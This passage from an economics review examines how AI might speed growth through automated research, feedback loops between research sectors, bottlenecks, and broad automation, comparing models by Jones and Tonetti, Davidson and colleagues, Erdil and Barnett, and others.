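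Research also grew slowly in the historical data, while AI might increase it suddenly. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 partly because of this gradual growth, and they accept that duplication could be a problem if a country tried to double its research within a year. If many laboratories used similar models to choose experiments, the lower values of λ would be more realistic.

More research can also change which ideas people look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that innovate by combining existing knowledge. A company can combine similar ideas, which usually works but brings a small improvement, or ideas from distant fields, which fails more often but can produce a much larger advance. AI helps with both and makes the distant combinations relatively easier. AI also helps competitors, so better products replace each successful one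 sooner.

In a theoretical model, under certain conditions, a little automation leads companies to attempt more radical projects, while a lot leads them to return to small improvements. Total growth may still rise because innovations arrive more often, but it can fall if those innovations become small enough. The sensitivity table misses this effect because it treats every unit of research as equally ambitious. The model does not show how strong the effect is in practice.

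The table also holds U fixed for ten years, which leaves out the possibility that new discoveries improve AI and raise U further. It does not address whether AI could multiply research by ten while some steps still depend on people and equipment.

### Research that depends more on capital

Research input can also keep rising without further improvements in AI, if research comes to depend more on computers and less on people. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, separate the two in the idea production function:

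new ideas per year = B × K^β × L^γ × A^φ

K is the capital used in research, L is the number of researchers, and B is a constant. The exponents β (beta) and γ (gamma) show how strongly research responds to capital and to the number of researchers, respectively. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, but an economy can build more capital whenever it becomes richer. If AI raises β, investment in computers makes researchers more productive, their discoveries make the economy richer, and part of the extra income pays for more computers.

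This loop settles down as long as β + φ is below 1. With n for population growth, long-run growth is

growth of ideas = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − φ)

A higher β raises the numerator of the fraction and lowers the denominator, so growth is permanently faster even though φ is below 1 and AI has changed research only once. In the sensitivity table, by contrast, a single increase in research raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

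Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β from AI research, using 136 computer vision models described in publications between 2012 and 2021. The models classified images or located objects in them. For each model, the researchers estimated the computing power used in training and the skill of its authors. They estimated skill with a neural network trained to predict citations and journal rankings from researchers' records. They then compared models from the same year to estimate how much computing and skill each contributed to performance.

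Computing mattered more in this work than equipment does in most science. The results imply that a laboratory doing this kind of research should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. In most fields of US academic science and engineering, capital accounts for less than 20 percent of research spending.

Besiroglu and colleagues' preferred estimates imply that if all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would eventually grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year. The average from 1948 to 2021 was 1.2 percent, so growth would be 1.7 to 2 times as fast. If the economy could switch to the higher rate at once, productivity after ten years would be 9 to 13 percent above its old path, about the same gain as from doubling or tripling research in the sensitivity table. The change would take longer than that, because laboratories have to adopt the new methods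 and capital has to build up. Besiroglu and colleagues give no timetable.

The size of the effect depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that γ stays at 0.4 while β rises, so AI makes computers more useful without making researchers less so. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the formula reproduces the published figures, and it gives growth of about 1.0 percent when capital takes 10 percent of the research budget. If γ instead fell by as much as β rose, growth would rise from 1.0 to only about 1.3 percent. The second assumption is that φ is 0.5, which is more optimistic about finding new ideas than the estimates of Bloom and colleagues.

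The evidence also comes from computer vision, an unusually favourable field because researchers have large collections of labelled images. Extra computing power may achieve less where data are scarce or expensive, as in work on protein structures. Papers that report their computing in detail may also be the ones that used it best. Besiroglu and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other fields, because the same kinds of neural network are effective in many of them and because researchers can invest in better data. That is plausible for work done mostly on computers, but two image-recognition tasks are weak evidence about chemistry or medicine, where laboratories still have to make and test things.

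## Bottlenecks and feedback in automated research

The idea production function gives a TFP gain of 7 percent after ten years if research doubles, and 37 percent if it grows tenfold. AI can increase research that much only if the steps it does badly do not hold back the ones it does well. The increase could be much larger if discoveries improved AI itself, because research input would then keep growing.

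### When AI does half of the research

Consider a laboratory that spends half its budget on analysis, such as reading, calculating and programming, and half on experiments. Let a be the amount of analysis and e the amount of experiments, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, effective research input is

R = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/e)

If AI makes analysis ten times as productive and the laboratory runs the same experiments as before, R rises from 1 to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If analysis becomes a hundred times as productive, R reaches 1.98. It cannot pass 2, because extra analysis adds less and less without new experiments.

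The laboratory would do better to move money from analysis to experiments. A tenfold improvement in analysis then raises R to 2.3. R approaches 4 as analysis improves further, because a laboratory with free analysis can afford twice as many experiments.

| Productivity of analysis multiplied by | R, same experiments | R, savings spent on experiments | R if the elasticity were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
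| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 10 |
| Any number, however large | Below 2 | Below 4 | No limit |

Most laboratories fall somewhere between the second and third columns. A software company can rent more computers for its experiments, but cancer researchers who save money on reading still need five years of follow-up. Under the same equation as before, multiplying all research by 2 to 4 for a decade would raise TFP by 7 to 17 percent.

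If AI does a share s of the work and the elasticity is σ, the limit on R is

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

when the laboratory can move its savings. When it cannot, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.5, AI that did 90 percent of the work for nothing would raise research input by a factor of 10 to 100. Even if it only did that 90 percent ten times as productively, the factor would be 5.3 to 6.8, more than from making half of the work free. Once AI is good at some tasks, extending it to others therefore matters more than improving it further at the same ones.

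Benjamin Jones (2025) analyses AI in research in terms of the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. These can differ greatly between fields such as software design and cancer treatment, so a single figure for "AI in science" hides that variation.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Most of the evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another comes from ordinary production. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti collect it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). One survey of earlier studies puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can respond to cheaper machines by giving them more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity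 between tasks and choose 0.3.

They also look at what happened when computing became cheap. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above one, businesses would have bought so much more computing that its share of income would have risen.

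The evidence for research itself is thin. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an inconclusive attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for the computing power used in experiments. The uncertainty matters because the limit on gains from automation is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. If AI does half the work at no cost and the laboratory can spend the savings on the other half, research input rises by a factor of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by a factor of 16 at 0.75.

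Researchers may also find ways around a bottleneck, for example by replacing some laboratory experiments with simulations. That amounts to automating another task, so estimates that hold the set of automated tasks fixed would understate what AI can do over a decade.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same logic to explain past growth. In their model, a machine that takes over a task contributes little at first, because a firm makes the switch just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They write TFP growth as

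baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people's improvement at individual tasks and every source of growth other than better machines. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent a year, capital's share is 0.35, and machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the actual growth of TFP.

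They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but had never taken over new ones. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvement would have made little difference. The same thing happens in the laboratory above when analysis becomes nearly free and nobody automates the experiments.

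The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's analysis is how they measure automation. They asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. The answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation was really half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation caused most of growth. The elasticity matters less, since the share of growth lost is still 57 percent when the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

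### Slow acceleration in the simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, close to the values that Korinek and colleagues use. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks and output rises, which funds more research. As in Korinek and colleagues' model, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate research any sooner than it automates haircuts and building work.

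In one of two simulated futures, machines keep their historical advantage in the private business sector. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
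| Income in 2060 | 13% above a path of constant growth | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of feedback (threshold: 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The strength of feedback combines the returns to research with the use of capital in production. If it exceeds 1, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. With 1 percent population growth and a strength of 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though the economy would approach that rate very slowly. At a strength of 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent. The long-run forecast depends on small differences in numbers that nobody knows precisely. The forecast for the next few decades is more stable. In the private business simulation, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or people always keep 3 percent of them.

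Jones and Tonetti also calculate that output would rise by only 18 percent if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. This figure assumes the rest of the economy produces as much as before. If the workers and equipment no longer needed for cognitive tasks moved to the remaining ones, the same formula would give an increase of nearly 80 percent. Many office workers could not quickly become electricians, so the smaller figure is reasonable for the first years but too low for the long run.

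In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19 percent above the path of constant growth, but they lowered this to 13 percent in March. The January draft had no simulation based on the computer industry.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, gives 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario in the version it discusses. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones considers possible. This objection is serious because both simulations base their pace of automation on past machines, and even in the computer industry, firms automated only about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. A general AI system could take over many kinds of office work at once, but that would do little to speed up work such as rewiring an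 old building. Jones and Tonetti give this as an example of a task likely to stay with people for decades.

In research, the remaining human tasks may be less visible. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

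### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Aghion and colleagues ask under what conditions AI could produce a singularity, which in growth models means infinite output in a finite time. No real economy could do this, and the equations become unreliable well before that point, so economists read the result as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

The condition is easiest to see when people still do some of the work. Suppose new ideas follow the equation that Besiroglu and colleagues use, with exponents β for research capital and φ for past ideas. Goods depend on the stock of ideas A, capital K and people L:

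output = A^θ × K^α × L^(1 − α)

A fixed share of output goes into new capital. With a constant population, growth accelerates if

θ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

The first fraction is the percentage by which output and capital eventually rise when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. It includes the effect of the investment that the extra output pays for. The second is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research has 1 percent more capital. If the product of the two fractions is above 1, each rise in ideas leads to a larger one.

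With Korinek and colleagues' numbers, θ is 0.6, α is 0.4 and 1 − φ is 2.86, so the first fraction is 1. Even if machines did all research (β = 1), the product would be only 1/2.86, or 0.35. To reach the threshold, capital's share of goods production would also have to rise from 40 percent to about 79 percent. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not produce one by itself, whereas fully automating production would raise growth dramatically.

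The formula holds the exponents fixed, which assumes an elasticity of 1. When tasks are harder to substitute, the Baumol effect weakens the feedback as growth proceeds. Aghion and colleagues show that this can prevent explosive growth. They also describe a case in which AI reduces growth. If some steps of innovation still need people, and AI helps rivals quickly copy or displace each new product, companies may have less reason to pay for the human research.

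### Feedback between research sectors

A single idea production function treats AI software, computer chips and corn as one technology with one rate of diminishing returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model a network of research sectors that use one another's results. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let the software do more work.

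The argument starts from the usual semi-endogenous assumption that ideas get harder to find. Automation adds two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one sector improves the AI that does research there and in other sectors. Economic feedback occurs when better technology raises output and some of that output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

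The exact threshold is defined using a table of how much each technology's rate of progress responds to a 1 percent rise in the level of each technology, including itself. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a small improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the model, explain that progress accelerates by itself when this eigenvalue is above 1. Several weak feedback loops can pass the threshold together, even if no single sector would pass it alone.

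A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the amount of research AI can do is proportional to the quality of its software multiplied by the quality of its chips. Economic feedback is left out. The threshold then becomes a sum over the research sectors:

sum of (share of research done by AI × return to research) > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ), the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research on it rises by 1 percent. For software, Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1. For chips, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies 1/0.2, or 5. Whether progress accelerates depends on the sum of these returns, each multiplied by the share of that research AI does. If AI does all the research on software and none on chips, the sum is 1, and software improves at a constant rate even if human effort doesn't grow. If AI also does 5 percent of the research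 on chips, the sum is 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.25, and progress accelerates.

These illustrative numbers help explain Davidson and colleagues' main result. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The illustration also shows how sensitive such a result is to the assumed returns. If the return to software research were 0.7 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.95 and progress would slow down.

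How soon growth becomes fast depends on the initial growth rate. Suppose each 1 percent rise in the level of a technology raises its growth rate by 0.25 percent. A technology that begins by tripling every year would become infinite after 3.6 years, while one that begins by growing 1 percent a year would take 400 years. AI software has been improving at roughly the faster rate, whereas the ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model begin by growing 1 percent a year. They attribute the slow explosion in their computer-industry simulation to weak links, but the slow initial growth must contribute too.

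Korinek, one of the four economists behind the model, has also given a shorter time, saying in an interview that full automation of AI research could lead to a singularity "within as little as three years" (*One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole, 2026). He does not say in the interview which assumptions give three years instead of six. Both figures are measured from the moment AI takes over the research, and neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

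### Objections to the explosion result

The laboratory example shows why bottlenecks threaten this kind of feedback. When AI does half the work, a 1 percent improvement in AI initially raises research input by 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, analysis takes up 24 percent of the budget once it is ten times as productive, and a further 1 percent improvement in AI raises research input by 0.24 percent. Once analysis is a hundred times as productive, the same improvement adds 0.09 percent. A feedback loop that began above the threshold could soon fall below it.

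Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree in principle, since income in their own model becomes infinite once machines do everything. The two groups disagree about speed. Jones and Tonetti use historical data to set how quickly firms automate new tasks, while the result of Davidson and colleagues requires a faster pace, which will not occur if experiments or human judgement remain necessary for long.

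Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automated research would probably still lead to a technological explosion, but later than standard growth models imply. These models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the starting number is a thousand or a billion. But a billion AI researchers would need a billion useful things to do at once, and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. This problem would remain even if AI could do every task. In the idea production function, λ would fall as research grew.

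Economic feedback also has limits. An AI company that earns more can order more chips, but somebody has to make them and find electricity to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also consider the possibility that investment in AI will outgrow what the economy can pay for before AI raises output enough to support it.

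### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues apply these ideas to AI companies. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Some definitions of "recursive self-improvement" would cover almost any technology that helps to improve itself, so the team asks a narrower question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

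It would if

return to research × effect of AI's ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability > 1

They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so algorithms that need a third of the computing are three times as efficient. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled.

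For ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. They estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The condition then becomes

1 × (effect of AI's ability on research effort) × 6.5 > 1

or an effect above 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

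Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Around the start of that period, studies of AI's effect on engineers found no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent, which would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

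The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate such effects and because faster engineers do not speed up experiments by the same amount. But a recent increase may not show up in an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They do not rule out that AI research will pass the threshold soon.

The threshold is uncertain. Other estimates of progress in algorithms range from 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10 times a year for all methods together. If research inputs are still tripling, the lower estimate would raise the threshold to about 18 percent and the higher one would lower it to about 7 percent, which AI research would already have passed. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used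 to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs means a lower return to research and so a higher threshold. The calculation gives little reason for confidence that the loop is above or below the threshold.

AI companies' accounts contain much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much the companies spend on running AI models for research, and few reliable figures on the computing used to train models since 2024. They ask companies to publish their spending on researchers, data, experiments and AI labour, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. An ideal experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The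 answers would help show how strongly experiments limit AI research, which matters because one estimate attributes 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

Existing data also don't show whether faster AI research would make AI more useful elsewhere. AI may become much better at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making a program run faster, without becoming better at the messy work that makes up most of the economy. AI research would then accelerate while GDP hardly changed. Progress could also come in spurts. If two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, efficiency only doubles, and the spurt ends unless AI can improve the other process too.

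Some improvements in algorithms also seem to work best in very large models. If so, better algorithms could keep raising AI's ability only if companies kept adding computing power, and the feedback loop would depend on chip factories and power stations as well as software.

### Korinek's two models

Korinek worked on both the model by Davidson and colleagues and the scenarios for 2030, in which faster discovery adds very little. The two models describe different processes.

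| Assumption | Scenarios for 2030 | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI increases research | It raises GDP, which enlarges the research budget | It does research tasks itself |
| How research affects AI | No effect | Better technology lets AI do more research |
| Research sectors | One, with average returns for the economy | Several, each using the others' results |
| Automation of research | Same as in the economy as a whole | Complete in software, 5% in other sectors |
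| Starting point | AI of the mid-2020s | AI that can do all software research |

If AI did research tasks directly, the effect in the scenarios would be much larger, but growth would not explode, because even a tenfold increase in research gives only a level effect rather than permanently faster growth.

Adding feedback is not enough either if research has average returns. At the economy-wide value of 0.35, fully automating research would contribute 0.35 through better AI and another 0.35 through the extra capital that higher output pays for, and the total of 0.70 is still below the threshold. The explosion therefore requires both that research improve the AI that does it and that returns in the fields that improve AI be well above the average for the economy. The division into sectors matters because it allows for those higher returns. Economic feedback explains less of the difference, since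 higher output pays for more research in both models.

The scenarios end in 2030, while the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation begin only when AI does all software research. If that happened in 2028, their singularity could come as late as 2034. Discovery might still have added little to GDP by 2030, so the two models need not contradict each other about that year, though they would differ sharply about later years.

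## Whether research or ordinary automation adds more to growth

Tabarrok ranks science first among the effects Acemoglu leaves out, and the heads of the leading AI companies have similar expectations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives biology and neuroscience a central place in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hopes AI will cure all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

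Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this view is very likely wrong. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will add more to growth by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They think growth could eventually be ten times as fast as today, and they accept that an AI system able to do only research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they argue that an AI system able to do research could also do most other jobs, and would create more value in those jobs.

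### Research in past growth

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of TFP growth to research paid for by private firms. Public research accounts for about a quarter of research spending, but its benefits probably spread more widely. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that it produces a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Research therefore contributes 0.4 points in total, half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Extra capital per worker accounts for around half of labour productivity growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

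The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and, by their figures, $1 trillion in private research. Capital and research contribute to growth in the same five-to-one ratio, 50 percent and 10 percent. The match is less exact than it looks, because $1 trillion is roughly what the whole country spends on research, and businesses fund about three quarters of that.

Labour in general is a much larger target for automation than research. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent. Erdil and Barnett estimate that this is five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Because a company keeps only part of the benefit of its discoveries, it has less reason to buy AI for its laboratory than for its offices.

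### Spillovers and induced investment

Critics reply that growth accounting misses many of the benefits that research brings to other firms. The Bureau's figure does allow for these spillovers, but the allowance may be too small, because spillovers are hard to trace. Even if research causes only 0.4 points of growth a year, however, Jones and Summers' simplest formula gives a benefit of about $3 for each dollar spent, compared with $13.30 if research causes all growth. Research can therefore be an excellent investment and still explain only a fifth of past growth, because countries spend so little on it.

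When discoveries lead to investment, growth accounting also credits the resulting output to capital rather than research. If capital eventually grows as fast as output and earns 40 percent of income, 0.4 points of TFP growth lead to 0.67 points (0.4/0.6) of labour productivity growth. Research would then account for about 35 percent of the total instead of 20 percent.

Erdil and Barnett argue that research would add less to output than labour even if it caused all growth in total factor productivity (TFP), as Bloom and colleagues assume. On that assumption, a 1 percent increase in research eventually raises output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of a 1 percent increase in labour. Erdil and Barnett consider the assumption unsupported because TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

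But this comparison favours labour, because 1 percent of all labour costs far more than 1 percent of research. Suppose there are only enough AI workers to double the research workforce. If they worked outside research, they would enlarge the total workforce by about 5 percent and raise output by about 3 percent. According to the equation behind the sensitivity table, if they worked in research and laboratory equipment kept pace, the productivity gain would exceed that 3 percent after about four years. The eventual gain would be 16 percent, or about 9 percent with Erdil and Barnett's own lower estimate of the effect of research.

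Ordinary automation adds more to growth than research does when the economy can afford many AI workers. Doubling the whole workforce would raise output by about 52 percent even without additional capital, far more than doubling research would. While AI workers are scarce, society would gain more from putting them into research, though companies seeking profit might still put them elsewhere.

### Whether AI will take over research first

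Research could also contribute most to growth for a time if AI automated it years before other work. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual expectation as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion", in which AI would first improve itself and then transform factories and offices.

Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order, because most research jobs involve much more than reasoning. They judged that AI could do six of 14 medical scientist tasks from the O*NET database by abstract reasoning alone, including writing journal articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. They also asked GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of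 the work required physical presence or complex use of computers. They conclude that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

The physical part of this argument is still strong, but the part about computers is weaker now that AI systems operate software themselves. AI could also add a lot to research without fully automating it. In the laboratory example, AI that became extremely good at half of the work could raise research input by a factor of two to four while people still did all the experiments.

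AI research is the clearest exception to their predicted order, because nearly all of it happens on computers. In a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from her reading of METR's report on its investigation of Anthropic that the company has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

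Even so, Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could keep improving its own software for long without more computing power for experiments. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argue that the same value in AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Under the laboratory formula, research input could similarly rise about fivefold at most if AI did half the work at no cost and the supply of computing stayed fixed.

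Much of the economic benefit of faster AI research would come from AI systems that can do more ordinary jobs. An economist could credit the resulting growth to the research that improved the systems or to the work the systems do, and the two contributions would be hard to separate. Faster AI research would therefore not by itself show that research adds more to growth than automation does.

### Growth without new technology

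Automation can produce fast growth even if nobody discovers anything. Suppose an economy has machines worth $200, produces $100 of goods a year, and uses $40 of those goods as new machines. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. Replacing them takes $20 of the new machines in the first year, so the stock grows by the other $20, or 10 percent.

If the machines need people to run them and the number of people is fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before. With capital's usual share of 40 percent, doubling the machines raises output by only 32 percent but doubles the cost of replacing them. Growth therefore slows until output levels off at $159.

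If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth then continues at the same rate:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

or 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, which is 10 percent a year.

| Annual output | People run the machines | Machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $100 |
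| After 10 years | $129 | $259 |
| After 20 years | $143 | $673 |
| Eventually | $159 | No limit |

Technology never improves in either column. In the automated economy, statisticians would attribute all the growth to capital and none to TFP. A correct forecast of TFP could therefore miss nearly all of the change in GDP.

Full automation produces fast growth only if machines are cheap and society is willing to put much of its income into building them. If the machines cost twice as much for the same output, the growth rate in the formula falls from 10 percent to zero. If they cost half as much, it rises to 30 percent. Growth also falls to zero if society reinvests 20 percent of output instead of 40. The United States currently invests about 17 percent of its GDP.

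Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) include this mechanism in their case that AI could make growth about ten times as fast. They give three reasons: the AI workforce could expand quickly, a short burst of automation would raise output sharply, and AI labour would restore increasing returns to scale. Only the third reason depends on new ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that returns increase because a larger economy also innovates more. With increasing returns, growth in the example would speed up instead of staying at 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

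The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results require output to rise at least in proportion to capital. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually fades. This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but it matters less over a few decades. If a shortage of land or minerals meant that 1 percent more machines produced only 0.9 percent more output, growth in the example would start at 9 percent a year and still be about 5 percent after the stock of machines had increased tenfold.

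Demand may be a more immediate limit. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. Consumers would buy a smaller share, which could reduce the returns to AI innovation. The 40 percent reinvestment in the example might be hard to sustain, because companies build machines expecting someone to eventually buy what the machines produce.

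### Partial automation in GATE

*GATE* combines reinvestment with research. People in the model choose how much to invest, and adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive.

Growth in the model accelerates well before AI can do every task. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, on the default settings, annual growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of them. The modellers had expected explosive growth but were surprised that it came so early.

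The laboratory formula shows how partial automation could have such a large effect. Suppose AI does 30 percent of the economy's tasks at almost no cost, and everyone who did them moves to the other 70 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of (1/0.7)², or about 2. If that takes four years, it adds nearly 20 percentage points to annual growth. If the displaced workers do no other work, output rises by only 43 percent, or about 9 percent a year. In both cases, the extra growth stops once output reaches its new level, unless AI takes over more tasks.

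This calculation leaves out investment and innovation, so it does not reproduce GATE's results, but it shows that growth of that size does not require faster research. Acemoglu's inputs are far smaller because he assumes that AI makes a small share of tasks somewhat cheaper, whereas in GATE, AI takes over whole tasks across much of the economy and investors can keep adding AI workers.

GATE's forecast is weakest on the speed of the transition. Firms would have to reorganise, workers would have to change occupations, and somebody would have to build the data centres and power stations, all within a few years. Even if AI could do 30 percent of tasks, growth would be much slower if it took twenty years to put that ability to use.

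### Moll and Imas's range of 4 to 5 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) defend a position between Acemoglu's and GATE's. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They stress the enormous uncertainty and do not present the range as a forecast.

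They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while at 16.6 percent it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Four or five percent would already be a major change. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares such rates with US growth in the late 1990s, which it says the spread of broadband helped raise to around 5 percent.

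Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. They argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
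- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The assumption about spending is the Baumol effect again, and the assumption about buyers resembles Rungcharoenkitkul's concern. Bottlenecks in laboratories and in AI companies' computing supply give good reason to doubt the last assumption, at least within 15 years.

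It is less clear that all five assumptions are necessary. The automated economy in the example grows by 10 percent a year with no new technology. Moll and Imas themselves mention the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which growth reaches double digits with hardly any help from faster discovery. Moll and Imas's argument therefore depends more on the assumptions about the speed of automation and about demand than on the one about research.

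Moll and Imas have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would be only weak evidence for their baseline, because they would also win if growth were 10 percent a year.

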